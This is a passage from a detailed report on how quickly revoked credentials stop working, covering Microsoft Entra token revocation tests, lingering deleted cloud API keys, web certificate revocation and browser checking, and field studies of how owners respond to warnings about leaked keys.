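| Administrator resets password | Mostly 20–40 s | Often 2–5 min | Often 2–5 min |
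| Administrator enables multifactor authentication | Mostly 30–40 s | 40 s to 5 min | About 5 min |
| Administrator revokes refresh tokens | Mostly 10–20 s | Mostly about 5 min | Mostly about 5 min |
| Entra rates user as high risk | Mostly 2–3 min | Under 3 min twice, about 5 min once | Mostly about 5 min |
| User leaves the permitted network | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

At Graph and Exchange, revoking all of a user's refresh tokens, which Microsoft recommends in an emergency, took effect more slowly than deleting the account. ERNW suspects that the many results near five minutes come from some regular internal process. These services may store a favorable answer for five minutes from the first request, but nobody outside Microsoft can see whether they do. The location rule took effect immediately in every trial, as Microsoft promises in its documentation, but it did not revoke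 the token, which still worked inside the permitted network.

The results in the table are all well below Microsoft's stated maximum of 15 minutes, but they somewhat understate the revocation window. ERNW measured the time until the first refusal, and in some trials the service accepted requests after that, presumably because another server had not yet received the event. Three trials for each combination are also too few to measure rare long delays reliably.

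Some expected revocations did not happen during testing. A second high-risk report on a test user already rated high risk had not ended access after 20 minutes. Turning on multifactor authentication counted as a revocation event only when an administrator used an older per-user setting. When ERNW required it through an access policy, which is now the usual method, the token kept working.

Tokens without CAE sometimes stop working sooner than the documentation implies. ERNW summarizes earlier tests of Graph by the researcher Fabian Bader, in which deleting or disabling an account sometimes ended access for these tokens too. Bader ran each of the 15 scenarios only once.

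Reversing a revocation is slower. Microsoft warns that SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize an account re-enabled right after being disabled, and that Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. An administrator who disables the wrong account can therefore lock someone out of their email for over half an hour, which is a reason to hesitate before disabling an account.

### Deleted keys at cloud providers

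A deleted API key can keep working until the provider has updated all its servers. Leon measured this delay for Google in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23.

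Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Leon then ran five more trials from machines in the United States, Europe and Asia at once. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Asia. The reasons for the difference are not visible from outside. At four requests a second and a 49% success rate, about 1,900 requests would succeed in 16 minutes.

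If conditions stay the same, the next deletion has a one in eleven chance of taking longer than all ten trials, so the longest trial is not an upper limit. Leon also kept the request rate low out of consideration for Google, and more frequent requests might have found a server that was slow to reject the key later in the window. He advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching for use of the key during that time.

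Testers have found much shorter delays for most other cloud credentials:

| Credential or change | Tester | Trials | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google API key deleted | Leon | 10 | About 8–23 min |
| New type of Gemini API key deleted | Leon | Not stated | About 1 min |
| Google service account key deleted | Leon | Not stated | About 5 s |
| Google service account disabled | kabinet | Several | About 5 s |
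| AWS key or permission removed | Agavriloae | Not stated | About 4 s |
| Entra account disabled | kabinet | 2 | 9 s and 14 s |
| Alibaba Cloud permissions blocked | kabinet | 1 | About 7 s |

The AWS figure comes from Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*. kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a post by an independent blogger, reports a result consistent with that figure and is the source for the other providers. Its tests checked about once a second. Both sources' tests are small and can distinguish seconds from minutes, but not four seconds from six.

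The four-second delay in AWS can be long enough for a program to exploit. When Agavriloae reported it, an intruder could use a deleted key to create a new one before the deletion took full effect. AWS has since fixed this, but intruders can still interfere with other permission changes in a similar way. Agavriloae recommends first blocking the account with an organization-level policy, which the intruder can't alter, and then deleting its keys.

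Google's documentation is the most misleading of the three large providers'. AWS warns of a delay but gives no figure, and Microsoft gives a figure of 15 minutes, which is longer than most of the delays in ERNW's trials. Google tells users who delete an API key that it "can no longer be used to make API requests", which is false for at least several minutes. Google closed Leon's report without a fix because, as Leon understands it, the company considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem. Google's service account keys stop working within seconds on the same worldwide network, so scale alone doesn't explain the delay.

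None of these timings covers derived credentials. A program can use a permanent AWS key to obtain temporary credentials, and Frichette warns that some of these keep working after the owner deletes the original key.

### Choosing a token lifetime

NIST (2026) issued its final guidelines on protecting tokens, NIST IR 8587, on 15 September in response to incidents in which intruders stole or forged tokens at large cloud providers. The public comment draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), sets a baseline validity period for tokens but allows flexibility where other safeguards are available, such as the ability to revoke a token or detect its theft. This is the same trade-off as Microsoft's 28-hour token, except that the draft makes the longer lifetime conditional on the safeguard being in place.

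By that reasoning, a long-lived token is easier to justify for SharePoint than for a service where ERNW found no support for early revocation. An organization also has to know whether its programs request revocable tokens. NIST asked for comments on how widely government systems have adopted the safeguards that would justify a longer lifetime, so it evidently did not assume that they were in wide use.

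Vendors' documents describe how a product can work but don't show how customers have set it up. Galluzzo and Regenscheid make the provider responsible for supplying configurable controls and the customer responsible for configuring them. In Entra, an administrator can change the lifetime of ordinary tokens, turn CAE off, or define permitted locations by country, a restriction CAE can't enforce instantly. The high-risk event is available only with a premium license. Two companies that use the same product can therefore have very different revocation windows.

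Little public data exists on what customers choose. Office 365 for IT Pros searched 30 days of sign-in records from its small organization and found 38 sign-ins with CAE tokens: 24 to SharePoint, 13 to the administration site and one to the Microsoft 365 portal. None were to Exchange or Teams, although both have supported CAE since 2022.

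## Measurements of revoked web certificates

There is much more public data on website certificates, which anyone can collect from servers and public logs. Before signing a certificate, the issuer, called a certificate authority, usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to add a random code to the domain's records. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) reports that 95% of certificates in public logs are of this kind. Such a certificate shows visitors that the server holds the key for the domain, but not whether the domain's owner is honest.

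Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site, but only to visitors whose traffic they can divert, such as people on the same wireless network. If the owner revokes the certificate, browsers that learn of the revocation should refuse it.

### How a browser can learn of a revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of serial numbers that the issuer republishes regularly. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), by Geoff Huston of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, shows a CRL with 1,562 entries from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer. A browser could keep its copy for nine days. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found a CRL of 76 MB. To check the median certificate, a browser had to download 51 KB.

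With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead sends the issuer one serial number and gets back a short signed answer. The query delays the page by a median of 100 milliseconds in Firefox, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. It also tells the issuer which site someone at a given IP address is visiting. Issuers prepare the answers in advance, so they are not very fresh. In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) surveyed several popular issuers and found that all their answers were valid for about a week.

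With stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and attaches it to each connection, which removes the delay and the privacy problem. But a thief who runs an impostor server can leave the answer out, or keep attaching a favorable one from before the revocation until it expires. An extension called Must-Staple addresses missing answers by marking the certificate so that browsers refuse it without a current one. Firefox added support, but Chrome and Safari never did. In Let's Encrypt's announcement *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Aas (2024) adds that popular web servers handle stapling in ways that risk taking sites offline.

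Finally, the browser's maker can collect the issuers' lists, condense them and send the result to every copy of the browser in advance. The browser then makes no query when it connects to a site. A thief who controls a café's network can't remove a list that a customer's laptop has already downloaded.

### Why soft-fail doesn't stop an attacker on the network

A browser that gets no answer to an OCSP query about a certificate's status can accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). Most browsers that made OCSP queries used soft-fail.

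Suppose a thief has the private key of a bank's website and controls the wireless network in a café. The bank discovers the theft, and the issuer revokes the certificate. Half an hour later, a customer in the café types in the bank's address. The thief redirects the connection to an impostor server, which presents the bank's certificate and proves that it holds the key. The customer's browser queries the issuer to check whether the certificate has been revoked, but the thief blocks the query, and the browser accepts the certificate after a short wait. The thief needed control of the network to use the certificate at all, and that control is also enough to block the revocation check.

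Soft-fail checking can still help when a thief diverts traffic without blocking access to the issuer. For example, if the thief alters a bank's domain records, the browsers of customers on networks the thief doesn't control can still reach the issuer and learn that the certificate has been revoked. Browser makers considered this benefit too small to justify delaying every connection.

Browser makers had several reasons not to choose hard-fail. Ristić explains that browsers were slow to adopt OCSP after it was standardized in 1999, so issuers got little traffic and neglected their OCSP servers. When traffic came, the servers were often slow or down, and under hard-fail each outage would have made all of the issuer's customers' sites unreachable. Hard-fail would also have caused trouble with login pages on hotel and airport networks, because the browser can't reach the issuer until the user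 has logged in.

Liu, Tome and colleagues favored hard-fail anyway. They argued that issuers could use existing content delivery networks to answer revocation queries, and that visible failures would put pressure on unreliable issuers. Google reached the opposite conclusion and turned off OCSP queries for most certificates in Chrome in 2012. Microsoft decided in 2018 to do the same in Edge, according to *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (Lawrence, 2022).

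### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could send a one-byte message, claim it was about 64 kilobytes long, and get back that much of the server's memory, which might include the private key. OpenSSL kept no log of these messages, so owners couldn't rule out a theft. All owners of affected servers therefore had to do three things at the same time: patch the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

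Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, treated Heartbleed as a natural experiment, because outsiders can't normally tell which certificates an owner ought to have revoked. Roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to April 2014 yielded 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular domains. Many servers already had the patch by the time of the researchers' own scan, so they identified previously vulnerable servers from two features of the encryption software. This method recognized 98% of a set of servers that other researchers had confirmed as vulnerable.

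Three weeks after the announcement, about 90% of the affected certificates were on servers that no longer had the bug. Owners had replaced only 27% of the affected certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the revocations. After *x* days, the fraction of vulnerable certificates that nobody had revoked was about

0.830 + 0.179*e*<sup>−0.073*x*</sup>

The second term halves every nine and a half days, so most of the owners who were going to act did so within a few weeks. The first term never shrinks, so if the curve held beyond the three weeks of data, revocation would level off at 17% completeness.

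The issuers' publishing schedules don't explain the delay, since 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old when Zhang and colleagues downloaded them. Revocations also dropped every weekend, which suggests that people at the websites or the issuers caused the delay. Because the bug was widely publicized, most owners probably noticed the problem quickly. The study mainly measured how long they took to decide and act, and how often they never did.

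Even owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases. Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain this. One plausible reason is that a site needs a working certificate to stay online, whereas an old certificate that remains valid causes its owner no visible trouble. In another 4% of replacements, the owner reused the old key, so anyone who had stolen it could also impersonate the site with the new certificate. A fifth of the old certificates that owners replaced but didn't revoke were still valid for at least two more years. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine how many of these keys had been stolen.

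### What browsers checked in 2015

Liu, Tome and colleagues followed revocations from the website owner through the issuer to the browser. They took about five million valid certificates from 74 internet scans between October 2013 and March 2015, and downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. More than 8% of unexpired certificates were revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed. Servers were still presenting some of these to visitors, and they made up about 0.6% of the certificates in use. The owners had probably replaced the certificate on most machines and forgotten one.

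To test browsers, the researchers created their own issuer, made each browser trust it, and ran 244 test cases on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The cases varied in which certificate was revoked, whether the browser could find out from a list or by OCSP, and whether the issuer's server was reachable. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate and refused to connect when it couldn't get an answer. Internet Explorer came closest. Chrome on a Mac didn't check ordinary certificates for revocation. None of the phone browsers checked any certificates for revocation, and those on Android requested stapled answers but ignored them, even when the answer was "revoked".

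Chrome had a substitute called the CRLSet, a selection of revocations that Google sent to every copy of the browser. Revocations that were included appeared fairly quickly, 60% within a day and more than 90% within two days. But Google had capped the file at 250 KB, and it contained only 0.35% of all the revocations the researchers found. That figure counts every revocation equally, but coverage was also poor for popular sites. Of the 392 revoked certificates among the 1,000 most popular domains, only 41 ever appeared. Google also removed entries early, a median of 187 days before the certificate expired.

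The researchers described a deadlock in which website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked them.

### Certificates held by former owners and hosts

An outsider can also hold the private key to a site's valid certificate without stealing it. Somebody who sells a domain or lets it lapse still has the key, and the certificate stays valid until it expires. The same happens when a site leaves a content delivery network, a company that serves copies of the site from its own machines and often obtains and holds the site's certificate. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) counted how often this happened. They combined five billion logged certificates with revocation lists, registration records for .com and .net domains, and three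 months of daily domain lookups.

| Why an outsider holds a valid key | Domains newly affected per day | Median time until expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported the key as compromised | 347 | 398 days |
| The domain got a new owner | 1,214 | 90 days |
| The site left Cloudflare, a large delivery network | 7,722 | 300 days |

The rows cover different periods, and a single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy in 2021 accounts for most of the first row. The other two rows are underestimates, because Ma and colleagues could detect a new owner only when a domain had expired and been registered again, and could identify departures from only one network. They had no data on whether anyone misused the keys. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1% had links to malware or malicious pages while the former owner's certificate was still valid. Most of the former hosts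 are ordinary companies with no obvious reason to impersonate old customers, although an intruder could steal the keys from them.

If a certificate was revoked because its key was compromised, the time left before it expires matters only for software that doesn't check for revocation. After a sale or a change of host, often nobody revokes the old certificate. The new owner of a domain may not know it exists. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that customers who leave a delivery network usually can't revoke its certificate directly because they never had the private key. They can have the issuer revoke it by proving that they control the domain, but hosting companies seldom include this step in their procedures.

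Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found more recently that 2.7% of certificates for newly created domains expire after the ownership they were based on has ended, and that issuers revoke only 4.3% of these. Servers were still presenting more than 192,000 such certificates months after the domains had lapsed, including about 7,300 after someone had registered the domain again.

### The end of OCSP and what browsers do now

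In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in its certificates in May 2025 and closed its OCSP service on 6 August. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because a government could compel an issuer to record who visits which site. Cost was another reason, as Ristić reports that the service was answering about twelve billion queries a day. Some organizations had software that depended on OCSP. Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) reports that Google's issuer postponed its withdrawal of OCSP to May 2026 because users had asked for more time.

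Firefox now relies on a pushed list called CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in version 137, in April 2025. The issuers' roughly 3,000 lists total 300 MB, far too much for every user to download daily, so CRLite encodes the same revocations in a compact filter. This kind of filter saves space by allowing occasional errors in which a valid certificate is reported as revoked, which would block a working website. Because public logs list the certificates in existence, Mozilla can test the filter against all of them and add a second filter that corrects the errors. Users download about 300 KB a day on average, and Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours. The full delay between revocation and blocking is somewhat longer, because the issuer first has to publish the revocation and Mozilla has to process it.

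| Browser | Source of revocation data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox on desktop | CRLite, updated every 12 hours | All revocations of publicly logged certificates |
| Chrome | CRLSet, sent daily | About 1% of revocations |
| Edge | A similar short list | No figure |
| Safari | Soft-fail OCSP queries | No figure, but Let's Encrypt no longer answers queries |

The Chrome figure, about 35,000 revocations out of four million, comes from Mozilla. APNIC got a much lower count, 1,081, from a public tool for reading the list, but wasn't sure that the tool shows everything Chrome uses. Google tries to select the revocations that matter for security, so 1% coverage overall could mean much better coverage of stolen keys. Mozilla doubts that anyone can make this selection reliably, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason. The Heartbleed data support Mozilla's doubt. Nearly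 all the revocations that followed the bug should have carried the code for a compromised key, but only about 1% did.

Edge doesn't query issuers by default, though Lawrence notes that a company's administrators can turn on soft-fail checks. They can also require hard-fail checks for certificates from the company's internal issuer, whose servers they run.

Huston's test for APNIC in April 2026 casts some doubt on the table. He got a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it the same morning and confirmed that it was on the published list. Forty-eight hours later, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. This is unsurprising for Chrome, but by Mozilla's account Firefox should have refused it. Perhaps Huston's copy of Firefox had not downloaded the latest update, or CRLite is slow to include certificates revoked within hours of being issued. The test shows that the 12-hour interval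 is not guaranteed, though a single certificate is too few to estimate how often CRLite misses a revocation.

### Shorter lifetimes

In 2020, browsers began limiting new certificates to 398 days. *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) described Apple's proposal to cut this to 47 days, which the CA/Browser Forum adopted in April 2025. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. If nobody revokes the certificate, a thief who takes the key at a random moment can use it for an average of 199 days under the 398-day limit, 100 under the current 200-day limit, about 24 under the 47-day limit, and three with a six-day certificate.

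Ma and colleagues estimated the effect of shorter certificate lifetimes by recalculating how long outsiders would have held a valid certificate in the cases they had found. A 90-day limit would have cut the total days by 75% for compromised keys and for departures from Cloudflare, and by 87% for domains with new owners. A 45-day limit, close to the one planned for 2029, would have cut them by between 90% and 98%. For compromised keys, the benefit of a 90-day limit comes almost entirely from giving the thief less time. It would have prevented only about 1% of these cases, because nearly all the reported compromises came within 90 days of the certificate's issue.

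This benefit depends on the owner changing the key at each renewal. Certificates are public, so a thief who has the old key can also use any new certificate issued for it. Zhang and colleagues found that before Heartbleed up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key. A former domain owner could sometimes have got around the limit by getting a new certificate after the sale, because issuers may rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain. In 2023 that check could be up to 398 days old. The Forum is also reducing the maximum age of these checks, to ten days by 2029.

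APNIC objects that attackers now finish their work in hours, so cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 hardly matters. This argument is good for a thief who wants one set of passwords, but weaker for a former host or owner whose access would otherwise last for months. Revoking a six-day certificate would add little protection for a browser that kept a revocation list until the list expired, because the list in Huston's example lasts nine days.

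Short lifetimes also force owners to automate renewal, since few will replace certificates by hand every few weeks. In 2024 many large organizations still replaced certificates manually, and they learned how slow this was when an issuer gave them one day to do it.

### DigiCert's mass revocation

On 29 July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, announced that it had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers because of a mistake in one of its methods for checking who controls a domain. In this method, the customer adds a random code to the domain's records as a new name under the domain. In some cases the name has to begin with an underscore. Some services let any user create names under the service's own domain, and the underscore prevents such a user from passing the check for the whole domain. Some of DigiCert's systems had omitted the underscore since August 2019.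 The mistake affected about 0.4% of the relevant domain checks, and DigiCert knew of no misuse.

Under the Forum's rules, an issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it can't rely on the domain check behind it. DigiCert therefore told customers to replace their certificates by 19:30 UTC on 30 July. Many customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, objected that they couldn't do so without interrupting services. CISA issued an alert about possible disruptions. Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefit accounts, went to a federal court in Utah. The court issued a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking the company's certificates for seven days.

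DigiCert then consulted browser makers and gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August at 19:30 UTC, four days past the original deadline. In the terms used for the five stages of delay, the extra time was spent on deciding. DigiCert knew exactly which certificates to revoke and could have revoked them in minutes. The customers had a reasonable case, since an outage at a hospital or a payment company does certain and immediate harm, while the chance that somebody had exploited the missing underscore was tiny. The argument for a strict rule is that an issuer that weighs each case will always hear from customers who want more time and rarely from the visitors at risk. (A provider told to cut off a widely used AI service might face the same pressure.)

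Soft-fail checks work well when nobody interferes with them, which helps explain why customers feared outages even though browsers check so poorly. A visitor to an honest website on an ordinary network could reach DigiCert's OCSP service, and a browser that checked would then block the site. But an attacker on the network with a stolen certificate could prevent the same check, and the browser would then accept the certificate.

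Browsers' failure to check for revocations and owners' unwillingness to revoke are separate problems, and their effects multiply. Suppose owners revoke 13% of exposed certificates, as they did after Heartbleed. A browser that detects every revocation then protects its users against 13% of the exposed certificates, while one that detects a random 1% of revocations protects them against about 0.13%. Even in the first browser, the other 87% still work because their owners haven't revoked them. Some owners are unaware of the problem rather than unwilling to revoke. GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*, a joint study with Google, found 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025 although their private keys had leaked publicly.

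Issuers can also be reluctant to revoke certificates. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke about three million certificates because of a bug in one of its checks, but it had revoked only 1.7 million by the deadline, because revoking the rest would have broken too many websites. In March 2025, while preparing to turn on CRLite, Mozilla also changed its rules to press issuers to revoke on time and be ready for mass revocations.

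## Field studies of leaked keys whose owners were warned

In the Heartbleed data, an owner who didn't revoke a certificate may not have known about the problem. Several research teams have since collected leaked keys, emailed the owners, and kept testing whether the keys still worked. The delay the teams measured is therefore mostly the time owners took to decide.

### Working keys on public web pages

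*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the pages of about ten million websites for API keys and similar credentials that should stay on a company's own servers. The pages came from the September 2025 edition of HTTP Archive, a public collection of recorded page loads that includes the scripts each page runs. The researchers used a scanning tool, TruffleHog, which recognizes known types of key by their format, such as the prefix on a secret key for the payment company Stripe. It returned about two million candidates for 14 services, nearly all of them false alarms. The code-hosting site GitHub accounted for 1.9 million of the candidates, because the tool's pattern for GitHub tokens also matches common session and tracking numbers.

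To pick out the real keys, the researchers used each candidate to send a harmless request to the service it seemed to be for. For AWS, the request only looks up which account the key belongs to. The services accepted 1,748 keys, which appeared on 9,804 websites. One key can appear on thousands of sites if they all load the same outside script. The 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to 4,270 private code repositories, and one set of AWS keys belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system.

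JavaScript files contained 84% of the exposed keys. Before a site goes live, build tools bundle the developers' code into files for the browser, and a wrong setting makes them also copy in secret values from the server's configuration. A key copied this way never appears in the source code that companies usually scan.

The researchers also searched for the first 15 characters of each key in nine snapshots from the previous five years. On average, a key had been public for 12 months. This is not quite the lifetime of a typical leak, because sampling keys that still worked in September 2025 overrepresents long leaks but also measures each leak before it ends. The owners were probably unaware of the leak for much of that year, since 39 of the 53 recipients who later acknowledged the warning had not known about it.

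### What owners did after the warning

The researchers sent 9,746 emails about 2,435 affected sites and outside suppliers, mostly to standard addresses such as "security@" and "info@" at each domain. More than half bounced. The researchers then searched by hand for contacts at banks, hospitals and public bodies, and in the end reached 71% of the recipients. In each email they named the service and the page, quoted the start of the key, and recommended both removing the key from the page and revoking it. They sent a reminder a week later. A program visited the pages and tested the keys every day for two weeks, and again on day 172.

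| | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks of the warning, half of the keys had disappeared from the websites, but only 26% had stopped working. By day 172, 44% had stopped working. About 22 keys a day stopped working in the first two weeks, and little more than one a day after that. Revocations after Heartbleed slowed in much the same way.

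The number of visible keys rose again after day 14, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental re-exposure. If somebody deleted a key from the finished file but didn't change the build setting, the next build would put the key back.

Owners' responses differed a lot between services. By day 14, 71% of OpenAI keys had disappeared from websites, compared with 62% for Stripe and 20% for the link shortener Bitly. AWS had the most revocations, 122 keys (55%), more than the 109 that disappeared from pages. Only one Bitly key and one key for the messaging service Telegram stopped working. An intruder with an AWS key can take a company's data and run up a large computing bill, so the key's owner has more reason to hurry. AWS itself may also have revoked some of the keys, because the researchers had contacted it as well.

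### Why removing a key does not revoke it

A key works as long as the issuer's records list it as valid, so anyone who has copied it from a web page can still use it after it is removed from the page. Removal only stops new visitors from finding the key there. Old versions of the page survive in caches and public archives, which is how the researchers could trace keys back five years.

A leak at CISA in May 2026 shows the gap between taking leaked keys offline and revoking them. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that a contractor had put the agency's passwords and AWS keys in a public GitHub repository created six months earlier. The repository went offline shortly after KrebsOnSecurity and a security consultant alerted CISA, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. AWS keys stop working within seconds of being deleted, so almost all of the 48 hours must have passed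 before anyone deleted them.

The emails from Demir and colleagues recommended revocation, so a lack of advice doesn't explain why so many owners removed their keys without revoking them. The researchers suggest that owners may think removal is enough, that the key may be out of use or harmless, or that it may serve several purposes and be hard to replace everywhere. These are informed guesses, because the researchers asked owners how the leak had happened but not why the key still worked.

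Some replies support the idea that owners considered their keys harmless. One company had deliberately published an AWS key that could only add data to a single stream. But several owners were wrong about what their keys allowed. A developer of radio transmitter firmware used by many drone and toy makers first replied that the leaked token could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access. A key that really is out of use is also the easiest kind to revoke, so disuse may explain why owners didn't hurry, but not why they left keys active.

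The 50,000 most popular sites revoked keys less often than sites ranked between 50,000 and 500,000, perhaps because a large site uses the same key in more places, which makes the key harder to replace. Sites ranked below 500,000 also revoked keys less often than the middle group, but a shortage of skilled staff seems a better explanation there.

The study tested keys for only 14 services, although the scanner recognized 557 types of credential. The follow-up leaves out owners whom no email reached, but an email to a general address can arrive without anyone reading it, so some of the measured delay may still be time before the owner saw the warning. Three services, Alibaba, Razorpay and Twilio, apparently blocked the researchers' tests, so the two rows of the table don't cover exactly the same keys. The most important limit is that the researchers tried to warn everyone, so they had no unwarned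 group for comparison. Only about 10% of keys disappeared in the first month of exposure without a warning, which gives a rough baseline for removal, but there is no baseline for revocation.

### Keys in open cloud storage

In *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) did a similar study of cloud storage folders that anyone could open. They scanned about nine million scripts and configuration files and found 215 working keys. They identified the owners of 160 and, starting in April 2024, warned them with the help of CSIRT.global, a Netherlands-based volunteer group that reports security problems. Where possible, the warning went to a named member of the security staff, whom the team sometimes found through LinkedIn.

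Five months later, owners had revoked 70 of the 160 keys (44%), had only restricted access to the file or folder for another 25, and had done nothing about 65. The share revoked was the same in the website study after a similar time, though the exact match is probably a coincidence because the teams contacted owners in different ways. Unlike in the website study, owners restricted access to fewer files (62) than the number of keys they revoked. One possible reason is that security staff are more likely than whoever reads a general inbox to know that the key itself must be revoked.

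Owners tended to act either at once or very late. They fixed 54 of the 95 cases by the day after the warning, and another 28 only after 20 days or more. In some of the 65 cases without any action, the owner may not have decided to ignore the warning. A spam filter may have caught it, the company may have closed, or somebody may have planted the key as bait for intruders.

In one case, a government body had left AWS keys in a public file, and the keys gave access to 230 storage folders. The owner restricted access to the file the day after the warning, but six days later it was public again, probably because an automated system had republished it with the old settings. After a second warning, the owner restricted the file again but still didn't revoke the keys. El Yadmani and colleagues suspect that owners choose such fixes instead of revoking the key because it may be built into several production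 systems, and revoking it before finding them all could cause an outage.

### Leaks from years ago

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for much older leaks. The company scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and other secrets, and in January 2026 it retested those that had worked when it first found them. It reported that 77% of the secrets from 2025 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. Most revocations therefore seem to come early, although each figure describes a different year's leaks. Some of these owners had been warned, because GitGuardian automatically emails developers who publish a secret. It sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025.

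GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its percentages cover only secrets it can test, and it estimates that about a tenth of working secrets could do little damage. Still, the website and cloud storage studies also found that most owners leave keys working for months.

The website study had no control group, but the retests can serve as a rough substitute. Judging by the difference between the 2025 and 2024 figures, the share of secrets still working after about a year in public seems to fall by roughly 9% over the next year. At that rate, only 4% or 5% of the website keys would have stopped working in 172 days without a warning, compared with the 44% that actually stopped. The retests covered code repositories rather than web pages, but the gap is large enough that the warnings very probably worked.

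Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, reports that the leaked AWS keys in its data that still worked had a median age of five years. AWS records when a customer created a key, not when it leaked, so a five-year-old key may have become public last month. Only 13.7% of the keys had a newer key on the same account, which would suggest that the owner had at least begun to replace the old one.

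### When the issuer revokes the key

An issuer can revoke a key without waiting for the owner to decide. In GitGuardian and Google's certificate study, described in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) first sent over 4,300 emails to certificate owners and got 54 replies. After three weeks, they submitted 2,193 certificates to the issuers, with proof that they held the leaked private keys. The issuers revoked most of the certificates within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian.

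The company puts the overall success rate at 97%, which is too high. By January 2026, 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired, and many of those would have expired without any campaign. The 97% counts every certificate as a success except the 84 that a revocation check still showed as good. Ferry and colleagues found another 78 still valid among those the check didn't cover, so the rate is at most 94%.

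GitHub has made this kind of revocation automatic for its own tokens. Anyone who finds one can submit it without an account. In March, GitHub (2026) extended the service to cover the tokens that apps use as well as developers' personal ones. GitHub revokes any valid token it receives, immediately removes the token's access to organizations' code, and emails the owner. One request can contain 1,000 tokens, enough to cover all 119 from the website study if they were of supported types. The service is hard to abuse for sabotage because the sender must already have the token and could do more harm by using it.

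Revoking a leaked token also breaks programs that were using it legitimately. Suppose a developer accidentally publishes a token that a company's nightly backup uses. If a stranger submits the token for revocation at two in the morning, the backup fails, and the owner may not read the email about the revocation until the next day. GitHub can't reactivate the token, so the owner has to create a new one and install it in every program that used the old one, including any that nobody remembers. The issuer knows what a token permits but not which programs depend on it. For a token that can only read public data, the outage could easily do more harm than the leak.

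AWS restricts what some leaked keys can do, instead of disabling them, and notifies the owner. ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* reports that 929 of the 7,590 active users whose leaked keys Truffle Security examined were under such a restriction. For 112 of them, AWS had imposed it at least three years earlier, and the keys still worked. The sample excludes revoked keys, so it doesn't show how many owners acted on the warning. But owners whose programs keep running under the restriction have little reason to replace the key.

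## Password resets and breach investigations

The standard advice after a password is stolen is to change it. A reset stops the thief from signing in with the old password, but a thief who has already signed in has a session and may have added other ways back into the account. Researchers have tested how many of these routes a reset closes at popular websites. Breach investigators have run into the same problem inside companies, where it can involve thousands of credentials.

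### Accounts that share a sign-in

Many websites let people sign in with an existing Facebook, Google or Apple account. Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) found in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* that 6.3% of the million most popular sites offered this kind of sign-in. They wanted to know what victims can do after a hijacker takes over their Facebook account and uses it to get into their accounts on other sites.

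The researchers played both hijacker and victim at 95 popular websites and mobile apps. As the victim, they tried six remedies, one at a time: signing out of Facebook, signing out of the service, changing the Facebook password, setting a new password at the service, withdrawing the service's permission to use the Facebook account, and ending all open sessions at the service. After each one, they checked whether the hijacker still had access.

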